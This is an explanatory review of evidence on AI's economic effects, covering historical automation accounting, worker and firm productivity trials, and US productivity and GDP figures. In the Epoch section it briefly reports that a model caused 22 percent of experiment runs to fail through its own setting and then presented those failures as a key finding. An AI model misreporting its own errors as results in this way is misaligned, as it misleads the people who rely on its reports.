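If automation has supplied most productivity growth for 70 years, it is already part of the trend that AI would have to beat. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through the arrival of electric power, engines, computers and the internet (Conversable Economist, 2026). Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next one. To raise growth above the trend, AI has to speed up automation or make machines improve faster after they take over tasks.

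In Anthropic's substantial scenario, AI takes over about 9 percent of the economy's work between 2024 and 2030, or about 1.6 percent a year. That is close to the pace of all automation since 1950, by Jones and Tonetti's measure. If other kinds of automation continued alongside it, the total pace would roughly double. This comparison is rough because the definitions of a task differ.

### How far to trust the 87 percent

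The result is very sensitive to the automation rate. If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum for g in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and b rises to 1.1, which is nearly all of TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti don't give the share of growth lost in this case, but their formula would put the minimum at only a few percent. Automation could still have contributed more than that.

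An error of that size is plausible. If automation had proceeded at half the rate, machines would have done 64 percent of the tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent. Few people could say confidently which figure is closer to the truth, and no official count exists to check them against.

The instructions to ChatGPT may also have pushed the estimate up. Jones and Tonetti asked for tasks that existed both in 1950 and today, which leaves out newer work such as repairing computers, much of which people do. They also told the model not to "neglect tasks that are fully mechanized now". The published instructions for car manufacturing even refer to the fraction of *farms* that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agricultural version. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and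 repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

The result also depends on σ. With σ at 0.1, the share of growth lost without further automation is 57 percent. At 0.5, it is 134 percent, which means that productivity would have fallen. That would require b to have been −0.9 percent a year, enough to cut productivity by about half since 1950 if nothing had offset it. This is hard to believe, which suggests that σ is lower than 0.5 or that ChatGPT overstated the automation rate.

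The main estimate of automation's share of past growth has changed with these choices. The January draft set σ at 0.5 and reported 134 percent, or 45 percent with the automation rate halved. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a seminar Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the share at "around half". The March draft reports 87 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes a σ of 0.2 to Jones and Tonetti, which would put the share between 57 and 87 percent.

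One piece of evidence for their account doesn't depend on ChatGPT and depends little on σ. Economists can split productivity growth into a part that acts like having more labour and a part that acts like having more capital. In private business, the labour part grew by 2.3 percent a year while the capital part shrank by 1.0 percent a year. Machines haven't got worse since 1950. Jones and Tonetti argue that the capital part shrank because businesses kept spreading their capital over more tasks, which left less for each one. Other problems, such as capital going to the wrong businesses, could contribute to this pattern, but automation explains why the two parts moved in opposite directions.

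Automation was therefore probably a large source of past growth, though the claim that it produced most of that growth is a guess. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* also finds the historical accounting reasonable, but doubts that estimates from past decades will hold for AI.

### When machines took over farm work

American farming is the clearest case of machines taking over a society's main work. Farmers once threshed grain by hand, and one combine harvester now does the work of dozens of people. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, farm TFP grew 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021, which made farming about ten times as productive.

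New automation after 1950 accounts for at least 28 percent of that growth, a much lower minimum than in private business. Machines' lead over people was smaller in farming, and up to 1.5 percentage points of growth a year came from people getting better at their work and from other sources, presumably including better crops and livestock.

Cheap food alone couldn't have made the country rich, since people don't eat ten times as much when food gets cheaper. Much of the gain came from workers who left farming and produced something else. Autor (2018) describes the general rule that labour moves from sectors where technology advances quickly to sectors where it lags, as long as their products are poor substitutes for each other. Jones and Tonetti cite Caunedo and Keller (2024), who found that better equipment was the main reason workers left agriculture.

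Farming's share of American workers fell slowly, by an average of roughly 0.4 percentage points a year over about two centuries. Much of that shift could happen as farmers' children chose other work. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, cognitive occupations lose workers equal to about 0.7 percent of the whole workforce each year until 2030, and in the extreme scenario they lose 3.8 percent. The extreme scenario would require people to change occupation about nine times as fast as they left farming, most of them in mid-career.

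If people can't move that fast, output will rise more slowly than AI's abilities would allow. Farming is an imperfect guide to how much more slowly. AI can take over office work much sooner than tractors took over farm work, because it can reach any office with an internet connection, whereas a manufacturer had to build each tractor and sell it to a farmer. The people who move may also end up in different kinds of work. Syverson (2026) notes that people who left farming went first into manufacturing and only later into services, and productivity in manufacturing was rising at the time. People who leave office work because of AI would tend to go into work that machines do poorly, where productivity usually improves slowly, so each move may add less to growth than a move out of farming did.

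AI may also move workers into different kinds of jobs than past technology did. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Schmidt and Seegmiller, 2025) combined measures of workers' exposure to new technology over almost two centuries with census data on occupations. It found that technology consistently raised demand for better-paid and better-educated occupations during the 20th century. A farm labourer's children could prepare for such work by staying at school longer. But AI is strongest at much of the work that school prepares people for, and an accountant who becomes an electrician has to learn a trade while giving up an income.

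Fears of a much faster change have been wrong before. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the expected disruption. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) recount that the disruption never came, and that a larger share of Americans work now than did then. Much of the rise in employment came from women taking paid jobs, so it is weak evidence that displaced workers found new work easily.

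### Why electricity and computers took decades

Electricity and computers arrived long before most of their productivity gains. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but Rinehart, drawing on Paul David's research, says that factory electrification gained momentum in the United States only after 1914–17. Owners first had to rebuild factories designed around one central steam-driven shaft, according to survival8's (2026) write-up of a talk by Jones. Productivity growth picked up in the 1920s, about half a century after Edison's experiments.

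Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which is now known as the Solow paradox. Fortune (2026) describes a lull between the 1970s and the 1990s, when massive investment in information technology failed to make businesses more efficient. By 1993 almost half of American workers used a computer keyboard at work, according to Quartz (2026). A productivity boom came soon afterwards. Syverson reports that output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s.

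He estimates that booms of this kind have added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, raising output per hour by 10 to 35 percent over the whole boom. If AI did the same for the entire world, growth would rise from about 3 percent a year to 4 to 4.5 percent, then fall back. Gross world product would end up far above the lowest benchmark for a substantial gain, but its growth rate would never have doubled.

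#### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be a measurement error. To use a new technology well, a business has to train its staff and redesign how they work. This is an investment, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output. As a result, measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

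Suppose ten employees produce $100 of goods a day, and one of them spends a day redesigning the work around AI. The business produces $90 of goods that day, so productivity seems to fall by 10 percent. If the redesign is worth $10, true output is still $100. The next day all ten return to their usual work, and the better design lets them produce $102. Productivity now seems to be 2 percent higher than before the redesign, although the extra $2 is a return on the unrecorded $10 investment.

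For earlier technologies, Syverson and his coauthors found that the understatement could last well over a decade and that the accumulated error could exceed 10 percent. He concludes that slow productivity growth during the spread of AI wouldn't prove that AI has no effect. He is right, but this also makes the J-curve theory hard to test, because flat productivity is consistent with both a delayed boom and no boom. Researchers could tell the two apart sooner by measuring how much businesses spend on retraining and reorganisation. Even if the theory is correct, consumers benefit little from the unmeasured output in the meantime, because it consists of investments such as redesigned workflows rather than things they can buy.

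#### Would AI be faster?

AI runs on equipment that most offices already have, whereas electricity needed new wiring and computers needed new hardware on every desk. Within about three years of ChatGPT's release, firms that account for a third of US employment were using AI for at least a few tasks. Unlike electric motors, which couldn't help redesign factories, AI can also do some of the reorganising, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records.

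A fifty-year delay therefore seems too long for AI in office work, but a delay of several years still seems likely. A hospital that lets software triage patients, for example, has to decide who is responsible for the software's mistakes, retrain its nurses and perhaps wait for a regulator. The older pace may be a better guide for physical work, because someone has to build the robots, and owners of warehouses and kitchens designed for people may wait until their equipment wears out before they rebuild.

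## Do faster tasks make workers and firms more productive?

When workers do one task faster, their company's total output usually rises by a smaller percentage than their speed on that task. A programmer who writes code in half the time still has to check it, wait for a colleague to approve it and find something useful to do with the hours saved. Some workers may gain more than the time saved, because they do their remaining tasks better. Researchers have measured AI's effect on single tasks many times, but its effect on whole jobs and companies much less often.

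### Single tasks

*What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas) reviews the research up to March 2026. In most of the early trials, researchers gave people a short, well-defined task and timed them. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server, and those with an AI coding assistant finished 55.8 percent faster. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 professionals, and those with ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The agents resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour on average, but the least experienced gained more than 30 percent and the most skilled gained almost nothing.

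AI's effect on productivity depends heavily on the task. In a trial with 758 consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that those given GPT-4 finished suitable tasks 25 percent faster and produced better work. On a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted its wrong answers.

More recent trials of office work have looked mainly at quality. In a study of 776 employees at Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) found that AI improved the product ideas of both individuals and teams. Cruces and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Imas, the assistant improved everyone's answers and closed about three-quarters of the gap between people with more and less education. Most of the gap returned when they worked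 without it, so using the assistant had not taught them the skill.

### Developers working on their own projects

Researchers have studied software developers most closely, although computer and mathematical occupations make up only 7.6 percent of US employment. Cui and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. But the success rate of their attempts to assemble the program was 5.5 percentage points lower, so part of the extra activity may have been trial and error.

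METR's trial in early 2025 had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Imas reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the increase in task time ran from 2 to 39 percent. The developers also knew their code so well that AI probably had less to offer them than it would a newcomer. The gap between what they believed and what METR measured is the more lasting finding, because many later estimates rely on people's own reports of time saved.

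In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and 4 percent less for the 47 new developers (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

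METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

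Even without these problems, the results would be out of date, because AI can now complete much longer software tasks than it could during the trial. AI therefore probably speeds up software work more today than it did when researchers measured it between 2023 and 2025. Better models also make such trials harder to run, because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

### More work or more valuable work

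A developer who works three times as fast may not be three times as valuable, because people change what they do when some tasks get quicker. METR (2026) distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it ("old tasks") from the time it saves on the tasks they do now ("new tasks"). The gain in value lies between the two if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly.

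In an example from METR, an engineer works eight hours a day and, before AI, writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33 percent. If the engineer keeps spending four hours on each kind of work, the day produces four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain measured on the new mix of tasks is 50 percent.

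The gain in value depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) within the job, meaning how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. The table extends METR's example to other values of σ.

| σ | Hours on documents | Hours on pull requests | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 33% | 37% | 41% |
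| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 33% | 50% | 67% |

The engineer moves time to documents, the task AI can't speed up, when σ is below 1, and to pull requests when σ is above 1.

The measures differ more as AI gets faster. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, and σ is 1, the gain is 67 percent on old tasks, 124 percent in value and 200 percent on new tasks. METR calls something a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks but adds little to the project.

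The same effect appears across the book market. According to Imas, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Readers may still benefit, because they can ignore the bad books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the benefit to readers, beyond what they pay, could eventually rise by 25 to 50 percent, a large gain but far smaller than the increase in the number of books.

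#### What workers report

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look up the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed developers down,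 though the two groups did different work.

Output data from inside an AI company suggest a gain of similar size. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this would make a researcher more than twice as productive if the code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree. In a simple case where coding is half of the job and σ is 1, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If the new code is twice as wordy, the real increase is fourfold and output only doubles.

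These distinctions also affect estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory applied the time saved in conversations with Claude to every task of the same type, but METR doubts this is right. Claude may translate one paragraph five times as fast as a translator, but the rest of a translator's work may speed up much less. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), based on seven of its own staff, adds that people specialise in work they do quickly, so comparing AI with an average professional overstates how much time AI saves them.

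### What it costs to check AI's work

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. With AI, a worker spends 5 minutes giving instructions and 15 minutes checking the draft, and writes the report by hand if the draft isn't good enough. If nine drafts in ten are usable, a report takes 26 minutes on average, a saving of 57 percent. If only six in ten are usable, it takes 44 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes instead of 15, the averages rise to 51 and 69 minutes, so at the lower success rate the worker is slower with AI than without it. Faster drafting by the AI wouldn't change these averages, but better drafts or quicker checking would lower them.

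Checking also takes skill, and relying on AI may erode it. Shen and Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn a new programming tool, some with AI and some without. Imas reports that the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors.

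#### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The need for checking helps explain why models that do well on tests still save companies little work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch judged the results by the standard it sets for employees. In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. If employees had handed in the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision every time.

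A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that AI saves 65 percent of the work, because someone has to read everything to find the errors, which can be hard to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Two of the six rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, but Hong reports that none met the standard for employees. Epoch is one small organisation whose work suits AI better than most work does, so the test is weak evidence of how AI would do in an ordinary office.

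The savings may come suddenly, when a model gets good enough for people to stop redoing its work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* similarly derives that a small improvement in AI can produce a large gain in productivity. If the improvement lets AI reliably do the one step that people still do in the middle of a job, nobody has to take the work over and hand it back.

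The Remote Labor Index, a second measure of whole assignments, tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It counts a project as automated only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this as the quality "a paying client would actually accept". The best result rose from 2.5 percent of projects to 16.1 percent in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has released two newer versions since Fable 5 set that record, so the figure is probably already too low.

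#### Why businesses stop at partial automation

A company could pay for a more accurate model instead of checking the output of a cheaper one. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often not worth the money, because accuracy gets more expensive the closer it comes to perfect. Suppose a model's error rate halves each time a company trains it on ten times as much data. Going from 90 to 95 percent accuracy then takes ten times the data, and going from 90 to 99 percent takes more than 2,000 times. At some point it costs less to have a person handle the remaining cases.

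Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting goods, and surveyed 3,778 experts about how accurate the work has to be. They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the labour costs of such tasks, mostly by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people. The share rises sharply if one supplier develops a system and sells it to every firm that needs it, because the firms then share the development cost.

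The second case now seems more relevant. The 11 percent figure is based on each firm paying to adapt a model for its own use, but most firms now rent a general model shared with many others. The main argument still holds where mistakes are expensive, as in medicine or accounting, because even a cheap model needs a person to check the difficult cases.

### How workers can gain more than the time saved

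Workers can also use the time AI frees to do their other tasks better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on Kremer's theory of weak links, in which the quality of a product is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend more time on each of the others.

Suppose a consultant's report requires four tasks, and the consultant spends two hours on each. The quality of each task rises with the square root of the time spent on it, and the quality of the report is the product of the four task qualities. If AI takes over one task and does it as well as the consultant did, the consultant can spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three. This raises the quality of each of those tasks by 15 percent and the quality of the report by 54 percent. Using the saved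 time to write more reports of the original quality would raise output by only 33 percent.

The result depends on how much the work improves with extra time. If quality rises with the cube root of time, the gain is 33 percent whether the consultant writes better reports or more of them. If quality rises more slowly than that, the consultant should write more reports. Another hour might greatly improve a surgeon's plan but wouldn't improve a standard invoice.

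Automating one task also changes whether the next is worth automating. In the example, the first machine is worth using if its work is at least 65 percent as good as the consultant's was. The consultant then does the remaining tasks better, so a second machine has to reach 77 percent of the consultant's original quality and a third has to match it fully. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that economists can't work out the effects of automation one task at a time. They also find that businesses may have to automate several tasks together before automation is worthwhile, and that workers' income can rise when AI automates only part of a job. Measures that count how many of a job's tasks AI could do will therefore overstate how many people it displaces.

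No trial described so far tests this theory well. Most timed or graded only the task that AI helped with, so they would have missed any improvement in the rest of the job. If the theory is right, those trials understate AI's benefits for careful, varied work.

### From the worker to the team

Most workers depend on colleagues, who may not speed up at the same time. Imas gives the example of a developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings.

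Suppose a software team has 300 working hours a week. Each change to the program takes 10 hours to write and 5 to review, so the team finishes 20 changes a week. AI then halves the writing time.

| What happens to reviewing | Changes finished per week | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same people review, for the same number of hours | 20 | 0% |
| Some writers switch to reviewing | 30 | 50% |
| Some writers switch, but each AI-written change takes 8 hours to review | 23 | 15% |

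In the first row, unreviewed code piles up and the team gains nothing. Moving people from writing code to reviewing it turns the time saved into output, but the team loses most of that gain if AI-written code is harder to check.

In *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, Dubach argues that reviewing and testing hold back many real teams in this way. Dubach also cites DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which linked AI use to both more delivered software and more instability. This is only a correlation, but the instability is consistent with the fall in successful builds that Cui and colleagues found. Dubach expects tools that help people review code and catch mistakes to be worth more than tools that write more code.

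AI can also take a colleague's place. Ju and Aral (2025) had 2,310 people edit ads with either a human partner or an AI, then published the ads and counted the clicks. Imas reports that people working with AI were about 73 percent more productive on the text, but human pairs did better on the images.

### From the team to the firm

The most detailed evidence on whole workplaces comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about AI use to official records for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI affects. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who adopted AI and those who didn't. They found no effect on earnings, wages or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Workplaces that encouraged AI use didn't change how many people they employed either.

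Many of these workers said they were saving time. At firms that provided a chatbot and training, 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. Assuming an eight-hour day, their savings alone would amount to at least 2.4 percent of all working time at those firms. Workers may be overestimating the savings, as participants did in METR's first trial. Or the savings may be real but have gone into extra tasks, better work or longer breaks, which don't appear in payroll records.

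Pay and hours are also imperfect measures of output. If a firm gets more done with the same staff, the benefit may go to its owners or customers for years before it reaches wages. The Danish study is therefore strong evidence that AI had not changed pay by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that it had not changed output. The study also ended before coding agents came into wide use, so it does not measure AI's effect on firms in late 2026.

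More recently, Baslandze and colleagues (2026) used answers from nearly 750 chief financial officers of US companies to estimate how much AI raised revenue per worker in 2025. The gain was about 0.8 percent in finance and highly skilled services, and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. The executives expected these gains to roughly double in 2026. According to Imas, when they were asked directly about productivity, they reported much larger gains than their revenue figures implied.

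Even 0.4 percent in one year is a lot compared with Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66 percent rise in TFP over ten years. But the executives attributed their gains mainly to new products and to reaching customers more effectively, and a company that wins customers from a competitor doesn't add to the world's output. Similarly, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in seven experiments that customer service chatbots raised sales by up to 16 percent, but some of those customers might otherwise have bought the same thing elsewhere.

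Access to AI doesn't always help a business. Otis and colleagues (2023) gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs either an AI adviser based on GPT-4 or an ordinary business guide. After five months, the AI had made no clear difference to average revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those that had been struggling did 8 to 10 percent worse. A newer model would probably give better advice, but the owner would still have to judge which advice to follow.

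#### Reorganising the work

Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how much more a workplace can gain by changing its procedures. Two radiologists normally read each scan. Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal screening or screening with AI. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 instead of 109,692) and found more cancers (338 instead of 262).

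That works out at about 1.2 readings per woman instead of two. The clinics saved the time mainly by dropping the second reading for most women, which required changing the rule that two people look at every scan. If they had kept the rule and used AI only to speed up each reading, they would have saved a few seconds per reading. The trial was large and measured the quality of the whole service, so its result is more convincing than most, though it covers one country with experienced radiologists.

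Few workplaces seem to have gone that far. Imas cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which only 36 percent of workers felt properly trained to use AI. The survey also found that managers use AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff, so the people with the most routine work may get less help from it.

### Do people move to the tasks AI does poorly?

The earlier examples of reallocation assume that people spend the time they save on work that AI can't do. There is little direct evidence on whether they do, and some of it suggests they don't.

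Some developers in METR's second trial said they now chose tasks that suited AI's strengths. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, also changed how they used it. Over seven months, the share of sessions they spent fixing errors fell by nearly half, while they used it more to run code, analyse data and write documents. Anthropic estimates that the typical task became about 25 percent more valuable over the same period. Anthropic's data cover only work that people do with AI, so they can't show whether those people also spend more time with clients or colleagues.

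In Denmark, about 8 percent of chatbot users took on entirely new tasks. Among those at firms that actively encouraged AI use, 17 percent did. Much of this new work was producing content, supervising AI or fitting it into existing procedures. People are still better than AI at supervising it, but that work exists only because of AI and is very different from nursing or rewiring houses.

It can make sense for a worker to spend more time on the tasks AI does well. Within a single job, extra code can often make up for a missing document, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) may be above 1. But across the economy, extra code can't replace nursing care, and the gain in world output depends more on people changing occupation.

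Some people do appear to be changing occupation. Imas reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers who adopted AI were more likely to switch, and that the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster. There were too few of them to affect the average, and people who change jobs voluntarily tend to have good prospects. American financial executives expect routine clerical employment to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years while companies hire more engineers, data analysts and scientists. Most of the jobs they expect to grow are also done at a computer, where AI is improving fastest.

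## Does AI already show in national output and productivity figures?

AI shows up clearly in American investment figures but hardly at all in productivity figures. Output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous decade, but most of the improvement came before many people used generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images. AI may still be adding a few tenths of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, but an effect that small would be hard to detect because growth varies by more than that for other reasons.

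### The newest productivity figures

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026). Businesses produced more without any increase in total hours.

One quarter is weak evidence. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted all year, so it multiplies any error in the quarter by about four. A month earlier the Bureau had put the rate at 3.6 percent, but it raised the figure after the government revised GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). In the second quarter, productivity grew at a rate of only 2.1 percent.

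Longer periods are more reliable.

| Period | Productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth since 2019 has been well above its rate in the previous business cycle, but close to the average since 1947. It was barely higher in the past year, when far more people used AI, than in the years before. If AI were giving productivity a large and growing boost, growth should have risen over this period, unless something else was slowing it.

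The figures for 2025 looked similar. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, published in February 2026, estimated productivity growth of about 1.9 percent for the year. The economy grew by 2.2 percent while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month. Automation could produce such a gap between output and job growth, but the gap isn't unusual. Output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

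Tighter immigration policy may also have raised average productivity by removing workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose nine workers each produce $100 an hour and the tenth produces $50. If the tenth worker leaves the country, average output rises from $95 to $100 an hour, a gain of about 5 percent, even though no remaining worker produces more and total output has fallen.

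### The Federal Reserve staff paper

In November 2026, four economists at the US Federal Reserve published a review of the evidence, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that AI has had only small effects on national productivity so far. Growth has risen in recent years, but they find most of the rise came before generative AI spread. The effects on jobs also look small, though there are signs of change among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

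They did most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter. Their point about timing still holds, since later data can't change when the pickup began. The timing shows that something other than generative AI started the pickup, but not that the same cause is still at work. If that cause faded just as AI's contribution grew, total growth would look as steady as it does now.

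AI's effect on productivity is small so far, but Carollo and colleagues think it will probably become large and lasting, because AI is spreading widely, keeps improving and leads to other inventions.

### Industries that use AI most

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. The clearest case for an early effect is *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), a short analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker grew by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy. Output per worker in the sector usually grows quickly, but the average since 2010 was only 7.7 percent a year.

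The sector employs 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7 percent of output at 2017 prices. Growing 6 points faster than usual would therefore add about 0.4 points to national growth in output per worker, which is a noticeable amount if AI caused all of it.

However, much of the gain could come from producing AI rather than using it. A data centre employs few people and rents out very expensive chips, so each new one raises the sector's output per worker even if customers do nothing useful with them. The St. Louis Fed says only that an early AI effect seems possible.

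A wider comparison gives less support to the idea that AI already shows in productivity figures. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note from July, sorts industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But it also grew faster there before generative AI, and the gap between the groups has stayed fairly steady.

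The most favourable estimate comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares the change in TFP growth after 2021 in the industries where the most firms used AI in 2022 with the change in all other private industries.

| TFP growth a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
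|---|---|---|---|
| Industries that use AI most | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 points |
| Other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 points |

The two changes differ by 2.1 points a year, which would be a very large effect. But about two-fifths of that difference comes from the decline in industries that used little AI, and the economy was still recovering from the pandemic in those years.

The estimate is also too large for AI to account for, given how few firms used it. An industry could be in the top group in 2022 with only about 7 percent of its firms using AI. If firms using AI produced a tenth of an industry's output, they would have had to become about 20 percent more productive every year to raise the whole industry's productivity by 2 points a year. ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022, so generative AI can't explain the first of the two years. When Highfill and Samuels select the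 industries that used the most AI in 2018 instead, the estimate falls to 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so the true effect could easily be zero. They call their results preliminary.

### Spending on data centres

AI's largest visible effect on GDP comes from building data centres, which raises output whether or not the AI they run makes anyone more productive.

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other items include goods made abroad. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a US data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers. Investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and US GDP rises by $4 billion. If the company spends the same amount the next year, GDP stays at the higher level but doesn't grow further, so data-centre spending adds to growth only while it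 keeps rising.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate the contribution of investment in computers, related equipment and software after subtracting imports of such goods. Their figures cover the first nine months of 2025.

| Percentage points, annual rate | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
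| Technology investment, minus imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Total GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

Carpinelli and colleagues put the average contribution at around 20 percent of growth, although the rounded figures in the table give about 15 percent. The contribution includes ordinary office computers and software, because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI.

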